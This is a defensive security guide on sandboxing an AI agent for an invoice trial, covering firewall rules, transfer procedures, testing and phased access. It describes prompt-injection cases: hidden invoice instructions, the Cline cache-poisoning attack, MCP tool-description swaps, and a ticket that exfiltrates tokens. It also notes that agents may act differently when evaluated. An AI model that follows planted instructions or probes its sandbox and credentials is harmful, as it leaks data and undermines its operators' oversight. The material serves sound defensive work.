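NemoClaw blocks unlisted destinations, but its default list is fairly permissive for a closed test. During setup, the operator chooses a tier, a set of permissions added to the basic list. The table is based on NVIDIA's description of the tiers.

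| Tier | What it adds to the basic list | Use in the invoice trial |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Nothing by default | Best starting point |
| Balanced (the default) | Public sources of packages and AI models, and web search | Too broad, because the agent could install packages nobody has checked |
| Open | The same, plus chat services, Outlook and the project tool Jira | Unsuitable |
| Personal | Any address on ports 80 and 443, including most private ones | Unsuitable |

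Even the Restricted tier includes the basic list, which lets the agent send data to the public skill registry ClawHub as well as download from it. An operator can remove individual entries, but NVIDIA does not support features that depend on the removed ones. For the invoice trial, the operator should remove ClawHub and the public npm registry and add the company's package store.

If the agent requests an unlisted destination, OpenShell blocks the request and asks the operator whether to allow it. According to NVIDIA, an approval survives restarts and ends only when someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. An operator who approves a large file-hosting site to get one document has therefore permitted everything on that site for the rest of the trial.

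OpenShell blocks forbidden types of request only if the rule includes the setting "enforce". Without that setting, if a rule lets the agent read from the accounting system's web address but not write to it, OpenShell records a forbidden write and still forwards it. NVIDIA recommends this "audit" mode for checking new rules, which is reasonable with an imitation accounting system but would be dangerous with the real one.

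NemoClaw's protection also has gaps inside the container. When Pirch and colleagues tested it, the agent could not change its own configuration. According to NVIDIA's current documentation, it can, and operators should rely on OpenShell's network policy and credential handling instead. The agent and the agent gateway also share a user account, so a hijacked agent can interfere with the gateway or imitate it. A successful health check does not rule out imitation, because it shows only that some program is answering.

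In all, 11 of Pirch and colleagues' 16 attacks succeeded against NemoClaw, including one that read other users' conversations.

OpenShell itself has had serious flaws. On 25 August, NVIDIA announced fixes for 18 flaws in NemoClaw and OpenShell, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026, in Japanese). One, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, let a program escape from the sandbox. Another let a request bypass the rules on which parts of a website the agent could use.

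NemoClaw therefore works best as an inner layer, inside the virtual machine and behind the company's firewall. That firewall also covers traffic that OpenShell's policy does not. For example, since version 0.0.136, NemoClaw's installer and command-line tool have tried to send usage records to NVIDIA by default. Both run outside the sandbox, so the operator has to turn off the reporting separately or let the firewall block it.

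### The invoice agent's firewall rules

The invoice trial uses a firewall that handles only the three test segments and their internet connection.

| Order | From | To | Port | Action | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent's machine | Outbound proxy | 3128 | Allow | Requests to the model |
| 2 | Agent's machine | Imitation mail server | 993 | Allow | Read invoices and save drafts |
| 3 | Agent's machine | Imitation accounting system | 443 | Allow | Look up purchase orders |
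| 4 | Agent's machine | Package store | 443 | Allow | Install approved packages and skills |
| 5 | Agent's machine | Log server | 6514 | Allow | Send activity records |
| 6 | Test console | Agent's machine and both imitation systems | 22 | Allow | Administer them, load invoices and read drafts |
| 7 | Outbound proxy | Model provider | 443 | Allow | Forward approved requests |
| 8 | Outbound proxy | One name-lookup server | 53 | Allow | Find the model provider's address |
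| 9 | Anywhere | Anywhere | Any | Refuse and record | Block everything else |

Rule 1 gives the agent its only route towards the internet. The only entry on the proxy's list allows requests for text from one model provider.

Rule 2 lets the agent write a reply but not send it. Port 993 is for IMAP, a protocol for reading and storing mail, and an IMAP program can save a message in the drafts folder. Sending mail normally requires a different protocol, SMTP, on port 25, 465 or 587, and no rule allows those ports. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system itself in this way, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to ask first.

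A firewall cannot restrict the agent to looking up orders in the accounting system in rule 3, because paying an invoice also uses port 443. The agent's test account must therefore have permission only to read purchase orders.

The servers in rules 4 and 5 also need limits. The package store should not accept uploads from the agent. Otherwise, the agent could replace an approved skill with a malicious one, which would be reinstalled after the next restoration. The log server should accept records from the agent but not let it read any, because an attacker could use the proxy and firewall records to learn which attempts had been noticed.

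Rule 6 is the only rule that lets another machine, the console, open a connection to the agent's machine. The agent's machine cannot open a connection to the console. An administrator uses the connection allowed by rule 6 to put invented invoices in the mailbox and read the drafts. Taking drafts out of the test environment needs a separate procedure.

Rule 7 can be awkward to write because a provider's addresses may change. Some firewalls accept a name instead of an address, and some providers publish the address ranges they use. A published range may also cover other companies' services, but the proxy still checks the exact name.

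Only the proxy needs rule 8. The agent's machine has a short file listing the addresses of its five permitted servers, so it does not need name lookups and cannot hide data in them. It gets the time from its host, so the table needs no rule for a clock server.

Rule 9 blocks the office network, the company's login server, chat services and the rest of the internet. The administrator should add the same rule for IPv6 or turn IPv6 off in all three segments.

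The agent can connect directly to five services, none of them in the office. In the worst case, an attacker who takes over the proxy could attack the other machines in the control segment, because the firewall does not filter traffic within that segment. Each of those machines therefore needs its own rules that accept administrator logins only from the console.

### Mistakes that undo the separation

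The most tempting mistake is to copy in production data when the invented invoices seem too easy. Exporting last month's real invoices for even one test leaves the files in the mailbox, the agent's memory and every later snapshot, and sends their contents to the model provider. Adding harder invented invoices makes the test more demanding without that risk.

An administrator can also leave a session open on the agent's machine. If they are logged in to a cloud console in its browser, an agent that can control the browser can use the console too. SSH, the program that uses port 22, has an option called agent forwarding (unrelated to AI agents), which lets programs on the remote machine use the administrator's keys while the session is open. Administrators should turn this option off, use a separate account for the test environment and log out when they finish.

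Convenience features of virtual machines cause similar trouble. A shared folder gives the agent access to files on the host, and a shared clipboard can pass it a password someone has just copied. Both bypass the firewall, and virtual machine software often offers them during installation.

Real keys are also often left on the disk after the first installation. Someone types the model key into OpenClaw's settings to check that the agent works, then sets up the proxy and forgets to remove the key. The agent keeps working, so the leftover key is easy to miss. The safest fix is to cancel that key with the provider, issue a new one directly to the proxy and rebuild the virtual machine from a snapshot that never contained either key.

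## Moving data and results across the boundary

The invoice trial requires moving invoices in and drafts out. A firewall restricts which machines can connect, and an air gap leaves no network path between them, but neither checks the meaning of a file that someone lets through. Harm can still cross in a document, in the agent's output, through a stolen login or through an online service that both sides use.

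### Instructions in a permitted document

A firewall or virus scanner will not stop an invoice with a hidden instruction, because the file is a valid PDF from a permitted server. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they compared mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input, so the model cannot reliably tell the employee's sentences from the supplier's.

Supabase, a database company, wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data, and experimented with models that flag dangerous text. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

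Some planted instructions will still work, so the operator has to limit what the agent can do after reading them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the design rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

### Output that someone runs or another agent reads

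An administrator might ask an isolated agent why a server is slow and get an answer that includes a command to fix it. If the administrator pastes the command into a terminal on the core network, it runs with the administrator's rights, and the firewall can't stop it because the agent never connected to that network.

Some output can leak data as soon as someone opens it. A draft email can include an image stored on an attacker's server, with confidential text hidden in the image's address. The agent's network has no route to that server, but when an employee opens the draft in the office, their mail program may fetch the image and send the text to the attacker. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists image requests and links among the many ways to pass stolen data out.

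Another agent may also read the output. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose output other agents come to trust. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses gains the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even if it comes from a vetted component.

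### Logins that work from anywhere

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen access token to publish a new version of Cline, a coding assistant, on the public npm registry. This version also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), the rest of the package was unchanged, and the company published a corrected version and cancelled the token about eight hours later.

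The attacker could use the token without entering Cline's network. An agent on a disconnected machine creates the same risk if its files contain a working cloud password and someone carries those files out.

Short-lived credentials reduce this risk, because a token that lasts 15 minutes is useless to a thief who finds it an hour later. They require extra work, because some system has to issue a new token for each job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn against sharing one key among several agents. Some services can restrict a token to the company's own internet addresses, which stops a thief from using it elsewhere.

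### Online services that both sides use

According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker reportedly obtained Cline's publishing credentials through an AI agent that sorted incoming problem reports on GitHub. That agent had no access to the publishing keys. Willison (2026) summarises the researcher Adnan Khan's description of how an attacker could still reach them:

1. The attacker files a problem report whose title tells the agent to install a certain package.
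2. The agent reads the title and installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.
3. The code fills GitHub's cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes the older files to make room, and the code puts altered copies in their place.
4. Cline's nightly release job, which does have the publishing keys, loads the altered files. They steal the keys.

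Cline had kept the keys away from the agent, but the agent's job and the job that held the keys used a cache with the same name. A firewall in Cline's office could not have blocked the transfer, because it took place inside GitHub.

A shared mailbox, cloud folder, wiki or ticket system can join two networks in the same way. The agent needs its own account on each service, and nothing on the core side should automatically load what the agent writes there. The organization therefore pays for some accounts twice, and staff have to move files that used to arrive automatically.

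### Tool servers as bridges

Many agents reach databases through a tool server, a program that offers a set of actions and carries them out on request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, has become the usual standard for connecting agents to such servers. A request works like this:

1. The agent's software connects to an MCP server and asks which tools it offers.
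2. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the details the tool needs. The software adds these to the model's input.
3. When the model's output contains a tool call, the software passes it to the server.
4. The server carries out the action, often with its own login, and returns the result as text.

Suppose the firewall blocks every packet that the agent's machine, 10.0.50.10, sends directly to the customer database at 10.0.20.15. If the firewall lets the agent connect to an MCP server at 10.0.30.8, and lets that server connect to the database, the agent can still get customer records by having the server run a query.

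The MCP server connects the two segments at the application level by passing requests between them. The agent may therefore be able to indirectly read or change anything the server's login can, even though every firewall rule works as intended and the log contains only permitted connections.

The remaining limits are the tools the server offers and the rights of its database account. If one tool accepts any database query, the account's rights are the only limit. MCP itself adds little protection. The NSA notes that authorisation is optional in the standard and that many servers require no login. Those that do often don't distinguish between reading a record and deleting it. A server can also change what its tools do after someone has approved it, often without needing new approval.

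The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers used such a change to steal WhatsApp messages. They connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it with a malicious one after its second use. The new description led the agent to fetch message data through the trusted server and expose it.

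The two servers were connected only through the agent. *MCP-DPT* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a weather server plants an instruction that makes the agent leak email from a Gmail server. Anyone who adds a harmless-looking server to an agent therefore has to consider every other server the agent already uses.

An MCP server can also run on the agent's own machine, where it may store a database password. Charles Guillemet of Ledger told IT Brew that companies should watch MCP closely even on a segmented network. In the same article, Robert Barton of Cisco conceded that MCP's designers had not really had security in mind, but compared refusing to use it with refusing to use the internet in the 1990s. Companies may need MCP, as Barton suggests, but they can use it without connecting it to live records. Supabase, which publishes an MCP server for its databases, advises customers never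 to connect an agent directly to production data.

### How two permitted tools make a leak

Suppose a customer support agent has one tool that reads customer records and another that sends Slack messages. Each has a clear use, since staff need to look up customers and want to hear about urgent cases. A complaint then arrives with a planted instruction to look up the ten largest customers and post their details in a channel that an outsider can read. The agent follows the instruction, using the first tool to read the records and the second to post them.

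Neither tool has exceeded its permissions. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that each operation in such a leak looks legitimate, so the leak is visible only in the flow of data from one operation to the next. Putting the tools on separate servers does not help, because the agent receives the records from one and can pass them to the other.

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", says these thefts require three things: private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Removing any one prevents the theft, though a planted instruction could still make the agent delete or alter records.

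Approving tools one at a time misses the risk that an agent will read private data with one tool and send it out with another. An agent with six tools that read private data and five that can send data out has 30 such pairs, and each new sending tool adds six more.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools and confirmed that 1,062 of the tools could supply at least one of the three ingredients for such a leak. Those tools were spread over 370 servers, but only two servers had all three ingredients, so most such leaks would require tools from more than one server.

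The researchers then built ten chains of three tools each, nine of which combined tools from different servers. They published a page or message containing a planted instruction, had an agent read it and checked whether private data reached the attacker. They ran each chain ten times with human approval switched off. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs, and nine chains leaked at least once. The chain that never leaked combined web pages, work plans and a music collection, which the researchers thought were too unrelated for the model to use together.

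In a further test of one chain, the results depended heavily on the model. All 75 attempts failed against GPT-5, as did all 75 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while attempts against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually succeeded. All four models now have successors. The test used only three wordings of the attack, and an attack that succeeds 4 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of failing 75 times in a row.

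A single server can be enough to leak private data. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by General Analysis using Supabase's server, in which a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, filed by an attacker, tells the agent to read a private table of access tokens and post its contents as a new message in the ticket, where the attacker can read them. Supabase had not heard of any customer losing data this way. A read-only setting would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket, but not from sending the tokens out with another tool.

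### Safer ways to exchange data

The agent can work from a read-only copy of purchase order data instead of querying the accounting system. Each night, a program on the core side can export the open purchase orders with only the order number, supplier and amount. The agent cannot change the live records, and a leak exposes only the exported fields. However, the copy is up to a day old, so if an invoice arrives for an order placed that morning, the agent will find no match and question the invoice unnecessarily. Someone also has to update the export whenever the accounting system changes.

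**Fixed-format requests.** If the agent needs live data, the tool server can accept only an eight-digit order number. The server inserts the number into a query that a programmer wrote in advance, so a planted instruction cannot turn the request into a search of all customers. The instruction could still make the agent try one order number after another, so the server should accept only the numbers on the invoices the agent is processing.

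The same idea works for output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can cause the model to wrongly mark it as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent send other files.

A fixed format also limits how much data can leak. If the invoice agent can return only "accept" or "query" plus one of eight reason codes, there are 16 possible results, or 4 bits of information per invoice. At 40 invoices a day, the results total 20 bytes, compared with 80,000 characters for 40 letters of 2,000 characters each. However, a fixed format is less flexible, because staff cannot ask a question that nobody anticipated, and the agent cannot explain an unusual case.

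CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, recommends a one-way feed out of the core network for systems that run physical processes, such as those in power plants and waterworks. The plant network pushes data out to the AI system, which gets no standing access to the plant.

Suppose an agent looks for signs of wear in a pump. A program inside the plant sends temperature readings every ten minutes to a staging buffer, a storage area outside the plant network that records each delivery. The agent reads them there. If it recommends replacing a bearing, an engineer decides whether to do so. The guidance says language models will probably work mainly on business networks, possibly with exported plant data, and should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

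CISA and its partners prefer this one-way pattern but do not require one-way link hardware. A plant that uses an ordinary firewall instead has only logical separation. In either case, the agent cannot request a more detailed reading when something looks odd. The feed can also carry a planted instruction, for example in a contractor's maintenance note. The collected data itself becomes a target because, as the guidance warns, attackers can use it to plan more precise damage.

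The pattern works equally well for an accounting system. The nightly export of purchase orders follows it if only the accounting side can open the connection.

**Human review before import.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, including sending data out of the network. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Reviewing 40 drafts a day at three minutes each takes two hours, and reviewers can still miss an attack. Supabase expects people to tire of approving requests and warns that an attacker can place text where the reviewer does not see it on the screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can also hide data in invisible characters, which even a careful reader would miss.

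### One invoice in, one decision out

The invoice trial needs a transfer point, a procedure for deliberately moving data across the boundary. The firewall blocks the office network, so an employee carries each test invoice to the test console on a USB drive.

Suppose someone in accounts makes a test invoice by editing a real supplier's PDF. They change the names and amounts but overlook an instruction, written in white text, to accept the invoice and list all recent purchase orders in the reply.

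| Stage | Check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the file in the office | A colleague looks for real names, addresses and account numbers | Details in hidden text or in the file's properties |
| Cleaning it | A program turns each page into a picture and builds a new PDF from the pictures | Instructions in tiny or very pale print |
| Carrying it in | The test console compares the file's hash with the one recorded after cleaning | Anything harmful that was already in the cleaned file |
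| Processing it | The agent's account can only read purchase orders and save drafts | A wrong decision, or order details copied into the draft |
| Taking the result out | A program on the console accepts only the invoice number, "accept" or "query", and a reason code | A wrong decision in the correct format |
| Recalculating it in the office | An ordinary program compares the invoice total with the purchase order | A changed bank account, if the order does not record one |
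| Reviewing it | An employee compares the result with the original invoice | Whatever a tired or hurried person overlooks |

The cleaning program turns the page into a picture, so the line of white text disappears against the white page. But the agent then has to read the numbers from the picture and may mistake a 3 for an 8.

If the line had been pale grey, it might have reached the agent, which might then have accepted the invoice and copied the purchase orders into its draft. The orders in the trial are invented, but the procedure should also work with real ones. The program on the console takes only the three fields at the top of the draft, so any order details in the letter stay in the test environment. Staff can read the letter on the console to judge its wording, but the office uses a standard letter for each reason code instead of the agent's text.

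The false "accept" gets through because it is in the correct format. The recalculation catches it if the total is wrong. If the total is right and only the bank account has changed, the decision depends on the reviewer, who should call the supplier on a number already in the company's records, not the one on the invoice.

If there are only a few results a day, an employee can read the three fields from the console and type them into an office computer, so that no drive used in the test environment has to be plugged into an office machine. Someone will eventually mistype an invoice number, but the recalculation will usually catch this too, because the total will not match the order.

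## Testing the separation and deciding when to widen access

The invoice trial now has nine firewall rules, an outbound proxy and a transfer point. An administrator who reads every setting can still be wrong about what the agent can reach, because a rule can exist without being enforced. IMDA warns that underlying system settings can stop a policy such as network isolation from taking effect. It recommends negative tests, which deliberately attempt what the rules forbid to confirm that each attempt fails.

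These tests should come before the trial. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that new guidance for the payment card industry puts tests of the safeguards ahead of extensive tests of whether an AI system does its job. A company that tests the quality of the drafts first exposes the agent to hostile invoices before knowing whether the boundary works.

### The test procedure

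The tests have to run on the agent's machine, under the agent's account, because a test from an administrator's laptop shows only what the laptop can reach. If OpenClaw runs its tools in a container, the administrator should test once inside the container and once outside it, from the agent gateway's account.

A second round of tests should use administrator rights on the agent's machine, since an attacker who takes over the machine may gain them. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) similarly treats a system as separate only if it could not affect the security of card data even if an attacker compromised it.

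1. Write down the expected result of every attempt.
2. On a spare office computer, start a small program that accepts connections on port 5432, and confirm that another office computer can connect to it.
3. From the agent's machine, use every permitted flow: get an answer from the model, read an invoice, save a draft, look up an order, install a package and send a log record.
4. Attempt every forbidden connection and action, including a connection to the program from step 2.
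5. Find the record of each refusal.

Without step 3, the test would appear to pass even with a cable unplugged, because every forbidden attempt would fail. Step 2 is needed because a server with no program listening on a port refuses connections itself, which can look the same from the agent's machine as a refusal by the firewall. If the office program is known to accept connections and the agent's machine still cannot reach it, something between them blocked the attempt.

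| Attempt from the agent's machine | Expected result | Where the record should be |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the customer database, 10.0.20.15, on port 5432 | No connection | Firewall |
| Connect to the model provider without using the proxy | No connection | Firewall |
| Send mail on ports 25, 465 and 587 | No connection | Firewall |
| Look up an outside name on port 53 | No answer | Firewall |
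| Log in to the firewall, the switch or the test console | No connection | Firewall |
| Ask the proxy for an unlisted website, then for an office address | Refusal | Proxy |
| Send the provider a request with another key in place of the placeholder | Refusal | Proxy |
| Pay an invoice with the agent's test account | Refusal | Imitation accounting system |
| Upload a file to the package store | Refusal | Package store |
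| Read or delete a record on the log server | Refusal | Log server |

The administrator should also try to reach the agent gateway from an office computer, and repeat the network attempts over IPv6. If an attempt is blocked but leaves no record, the test counts as failed. The switch may have dropped the packet before it reached the firewall, which is harmless, but it may also be that nobody turned on logging.

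IMDA also suggests giving OpenClaw realistic tasks that involve files or applications it should not be able to use. For example, asking whether a supplier is also a customer might lead the agent to look for the customer database. This can uncover a route the administrator had not thought of. But if the model refuses to try, the firewall remains untested, so these tasks cannot replace the manual attempts.

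Human approval also needs a test in which the person refuses. IMDA advises checking that the agent requests approval in the middle of long tasks as well as short ones, and checking what it does after a refusal. A tester could ask the agent to tidy the drafts folder, refuse the deletion, and check an hour later whether the drafts are still there.

### Scanning every port

A short list of connection attempts covers only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) recommends port scanning as one way to verify that a segment has no access to the protected systems.

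Suppose the company has 40 core machines. Each has 65,535 ports for TCP, which every connection in the flow list uses except some name lookups. A complete scan takes 40 × 65,535 = 2,621,400 probes. At 1,000 probes a second, it finishes in 2,621 seconds, or about 44 minutes. Scanning all 300 office machines at the same rate takes about five and a half hours, so it fits in one night.

If the firewall discards packets silently, the scanner has to wait for each probe to time out. With a two-second wait, it needs about 2,000 probes in progress at once to sustain 1,000 probes a second. The scan will fill the firewall's log with millions of refusals, so whoever monitors the log needs a warning beforehand.

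A clean scan leaves a good deal untested:

- **Other protocols.** Each machine has another 65,535 ports for UDP, which sends packets without opening a connection. Many UDP services ignore packets they do not recognise, so silence may mean that the firewall blocked the packet or that the service received it and did nothing. Recording the packets that arrive on the far side settles the question.
- **IPv6.** An IPv6 network has too many possible addresses to scan, so the administrator has to list the core machines' addresses and test those.
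- **Indirect paths.** The scan does not show what an attacker could reach from the proxy or the package store. The administrator should repeat it from each server the agent can use.
- **Later changes.** The result describes the network during those 44 minutes.

The PCI Security Standards Council similarly wants testers of cloud networks to go beyond port scans and consider whether an attacker could exploit the permitted connections, or take over the management console and change the boundary from there. In the invoice trial, the equivalent test is whether anyone could log in to the firewall with a password found on the agent's machine.

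A scan shows very little on a physically separate network because nothing should respond, so the test is mostly an inspection. Someone follows every cable to its end, lists the network adapters in each machine, and searches for wireless signals with the machines switched on. For a one-way link, the administrator also sends data from the receiving side and checks that none arrives.

According to the PCI Security Standards Council, when a wider PCI DSS penetration test, in which a person tries to break in as an attacker would, finds nothing, that usually reflects badly on the tester. This seems too harsh for a scan of one small segment, where refused connections are the intended result. But it is a fair warning about any test without evidence that the tools were working. The office program in step 2 provides that evidence.

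### What a clean sample shows

An administrator short of time may test a sample of ports. If each attempt independently has the same chance p of getting through, the chance that all n attempts are blocked is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is above 30. So if all n attempts are blocked, the upper 95 per cent limit on p is about 3/n.

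For 300 randomly chosen combinations of machine and port, the limit is 1 per cent, which is more than 26,000 open ports out of 2,621,400. If only one combination is open, the sample has about 1 chance in 8,700 of including it. The complete scan takes 44 minutes and removes this uncertainty for TCP, so sampling makes little sense here.

Open ports also tend to come in groups, since one bad rule can expose a whole machine or the same port on every machine. An administrator who can't test every port should test the most common ones on every machine instead of choosing machines and ports at random.

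Prompt injection tests can cover only a sample of possible attacks, because an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways. If 100 invoices with different planted instructions all fail to mislead the agent, the attack success rate could still be 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who sends 50 such invoices has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The same rule is common in drug safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that finding no side effects does not prove a drug has none, and says reviewers should consider how thoroughly the researchers looked. For an agent, looking thoroughly means checking the proxy, accounting and firewall records after each planted invoice, because the agent can leak data and still produce a normal-looking draft.

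*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule applies to subgroups. If only 40 of the 100 invoices hid the instruction in a picture, the limit for pictures is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. Running one invoice five times does not count as five independent trials. Real attackers adapt to the defence they face, so even a correct 3/n applies only to attacks like those tested.

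### How often to test

PCI DSS is a useful benchmark because it sets specific intervals for testing segmentation. A company that uses segmentation to isolate its card data must test it at least every 12 months and after any change to the controls. Service providers, such as payment processors, must test at least every six months, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) confirms. The tester may be an employee but must be organisationally independent, so the administrator who wrote the rules should not certify them. According to Microsoft, the standard separately requires companies to review the settings of network controls every six months.

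These intervals come from PCI DSS version 4.0.1, published in June 2024. That version was still in use in July 2026, when Malone (2026) announced a guide to it in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*.

Testing an agent's separation once a year is not enough. If a mistake is equally likely to appear on any day, it goes undetected for half the test interval on average, which is six months with yearly tests, about two weeks with monthly ones and 12 hours with nightly ones. A script can run the short list of attempts in a minute or two, so there is little reason not to run it every night.

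| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Every night | Permitted flows and the short list of forbidden attempts, by script |
| Every month | Full port scan of the core machines, plus one use of each alert |
| Every six months | Full procedure by someone who does not run the segment, including indirect paths, a review of every rule and a recovery drill |
| After a change to the firewall, switch, proxy or hypervisor | Full procedure, before the agent runs again |
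| After a new skill, tool server or model, or an OpenClaw update | Short list, planted instructions and human approval; full scan if the change affects network settings |

A new skill belongs in the table even though it does not change the firewall, because it may install programs or use a permitted service in a way the earlier tests did not cover.

The nightly script runs on a machine that an attacker may control, so the administrator should not rely on its report alone. A second script on the log server can check that the expected refusals appeared on time in the firewall and proxy logs. If a refusal is missing, the boundary or the logging has failed.

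### Alerts and decoys

Between tests, blocked connections can warn of a problem. The agent's machine has five permitted destinations, so any attempt to reach a core system deserves an immediate alert. Other blocked attempts are less serious, and a daily list of them is enough. For example, an agent will sometimes try to install a package from a public registry because that is how most instructions on the web describe it, and an administrator who gets a phone call each time will soon ignore the calls.

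An alert to a person may come too late, since the agent in the PocketOS case did its damage in nine seconds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In the invoice trial, the switch could disable the host's port whenever the host tries to reach a core address. A false alarm would lose only about an hour of test time. The only exception should be for the exact attempts the nightly script makes at their scheduled time.

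Alerts on refused connections reveal nothing about an attacker who uses a permitted connection. Decoy credentials help with this. A decoy is a password or key that no task requires, stored where an intruder would look for one. The administrator sets one up as follows:

1. Create an account with no rights at a cloud provider, separate from the company's other accounts.
2. Issue a key for it and save the key on the agent's machine in a file with a tempting name, such as "payroll-backup".
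3. Set an alert for any attempt to use the key.
4. Use it once from another machine to confirm that the alert arrives.

Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so false alarms should be rare. An attempt from an unknown address means that the file has probably left the test environment, even if the firewall's log shows only permitted connections. Using a different key in each location makes it possible to tell which file leaked. The same method works with data. The company can list an invented supplier with a real, otherwise unused company email address, and any message to that address suggests that someone has copied the supplier list.

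Even without an attacker, the agent may try the key while looking for a way to finish a task. The firewall or proxy would block the attempt, and the administrator would learn something important about how the agent behaves around credentials. A lack of attempts proves much less, since a careful attacker may leave an obvious key alone.

### After a failed test or a suspected crossing

A failed test shows that a path was open, possibly since the last test that passed. The company should respond as if somebody used the path until the records show that nobody did. The firewall in the invoice trial records only refused connections, so it would have no record of a connection that a bad rule allowed. Recording permitted connections as well would let the company check whether anybody used the path.

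1. **Disconnect.** Disable the host's port on the switch, and close the open path at the firewall too.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Pause the virtual machine and copy its disk and memory. Export the firewall, proxy and log server records before the systems delete old entries.
3. **Revoke the keys.** Cancel every key the agent could read or use through the proxy, and end any open sessions, because some stay valid after a password change. IMDA advises replacing credentials immediately after odd behaviour, the disclosure of a flaw or the discovery of a malicious skill.
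4. **Rebuild.** Restore a copy from before the earliest sign of trouble. CSA advises extending the recovery to the agent's memory and its vector stores, which are searchable indexes of documents it has read.
5. **Inspect what it could reach.** List every machine that was within direct or indirect reach while the path was open. Look on each for new accounts, changed files and unfamiliar scheduled jobs.
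6. **Fix and retest.** Correct the cause and run the full procedure again, since one correction can open another path. PCI DSS also requires a repeat test after a correction.

The agent's memory is the part most likely to bring the problem back. Planted entries can look harmless individually, so clearing the memory is safer than reading through it. Clearing it also erases what the agent has learned about suppliers' habits, but that hardly matters in a trial.

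The inspection should cover the agent's work as well as the machines. If the path was open from Monday to Thursday, somebody has to recheck every invoice decision the agent made on those days. A company that has never practised these steps will probably do them slowly and in the wrong order, for example by restoring the snapshot before copying the evidence. Staff should time themselves during the six-monthly drill.

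### Granting one core connection at a time

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to deploy agents in phases, gradually increasing their access and independence, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back. They give no thresholds for these decisions, so a company has to set its own, preferably before the trial starts and people become impatient for results.

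Suppose the invoice agent has passed its trial on invented data and then worked from nightly copies of real purchase orders. Staff now want it to look up live orders through a tool server that accepts only an order number. The figures in the table are a starting point.

| Condition | Evidence for the purchase-order connection |
|---|---|
| A task needs it | Staff have counted the invoices that the agent queried only because the copy was out of date |
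| It is narrow | One tool server, one port and an account that can only read orders by number |
| It leads nowhere else | A new search of the network graph finds no core system except accounting, even if an attacker controls the tool server |
| The boundary works | The full procedure passes with the new rule in place, after 30 days without an unexplained refusal |
| The agent does the job well | 300 different invoices in a row without a wrong "accept" |
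| Staff can reverse its actions | Nothing to reverse for a read-only connection; otherwise, staff have undone the same kind of request |
| Someone is responsible | A named person has accepted responsibility and set shutdown triggers and an end date |

At 40 invoices a day, the agent reaches 300 in eight working days. Even if it has wrongly accepted none of them, its error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent by the 3/n rule, or about two invoices a week, so an employee has to keep reviewing the results. According to the joint guidance, agents may also behave differently during an evaluation. A good record is therefore a reason to grant a narrow connection but not to loosen its limits.

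Only one new connection should open at a time. If the agent gets access to the live orders and the real mailbox in the same week and then behaves oddly, nobody can tell which change caused it. With the mailbox, the agent would also have all three parts of Willison's dangerous combination: private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. If a job needs all three, the payment card guidance that Pogorelec describes recommends dividing it among agents with different permissions. In the invoice case, one agent could read suppliers' mail and pass on only the order number and total, and another could look up the order.

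Withdrawal should be easier than approval. The administrator closes the connection without waiting for a meeting if:

- the agent tries to reach another core system, or anyone uses a decoy;
- a negative test fails, or the nightly results do not arrive;
- someone changes the model, a skill or the agent's software, until the tests pass again;
- the agent wrongly accepts an invoice;
- the end date passes without a renewal, or nobody has used the connection for 30 days.

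After a change of model, the count of 300 invoices restarts from zero because the earlier results describe a different agent. This will annoy staff if the provider replaces its models every few months, but they can shorten the wait by keeping the old test invoices and running them through the new model in the closed test environment.

Some kinds of access should be withheld however well the agent performs. In its principles for AI in payment systems, the PCI Security Standards Council advises against trusting AI systems with high-impact secrets, which would include an administrator's password or the key to the backups. The ability to pay invoices should also be withheld.
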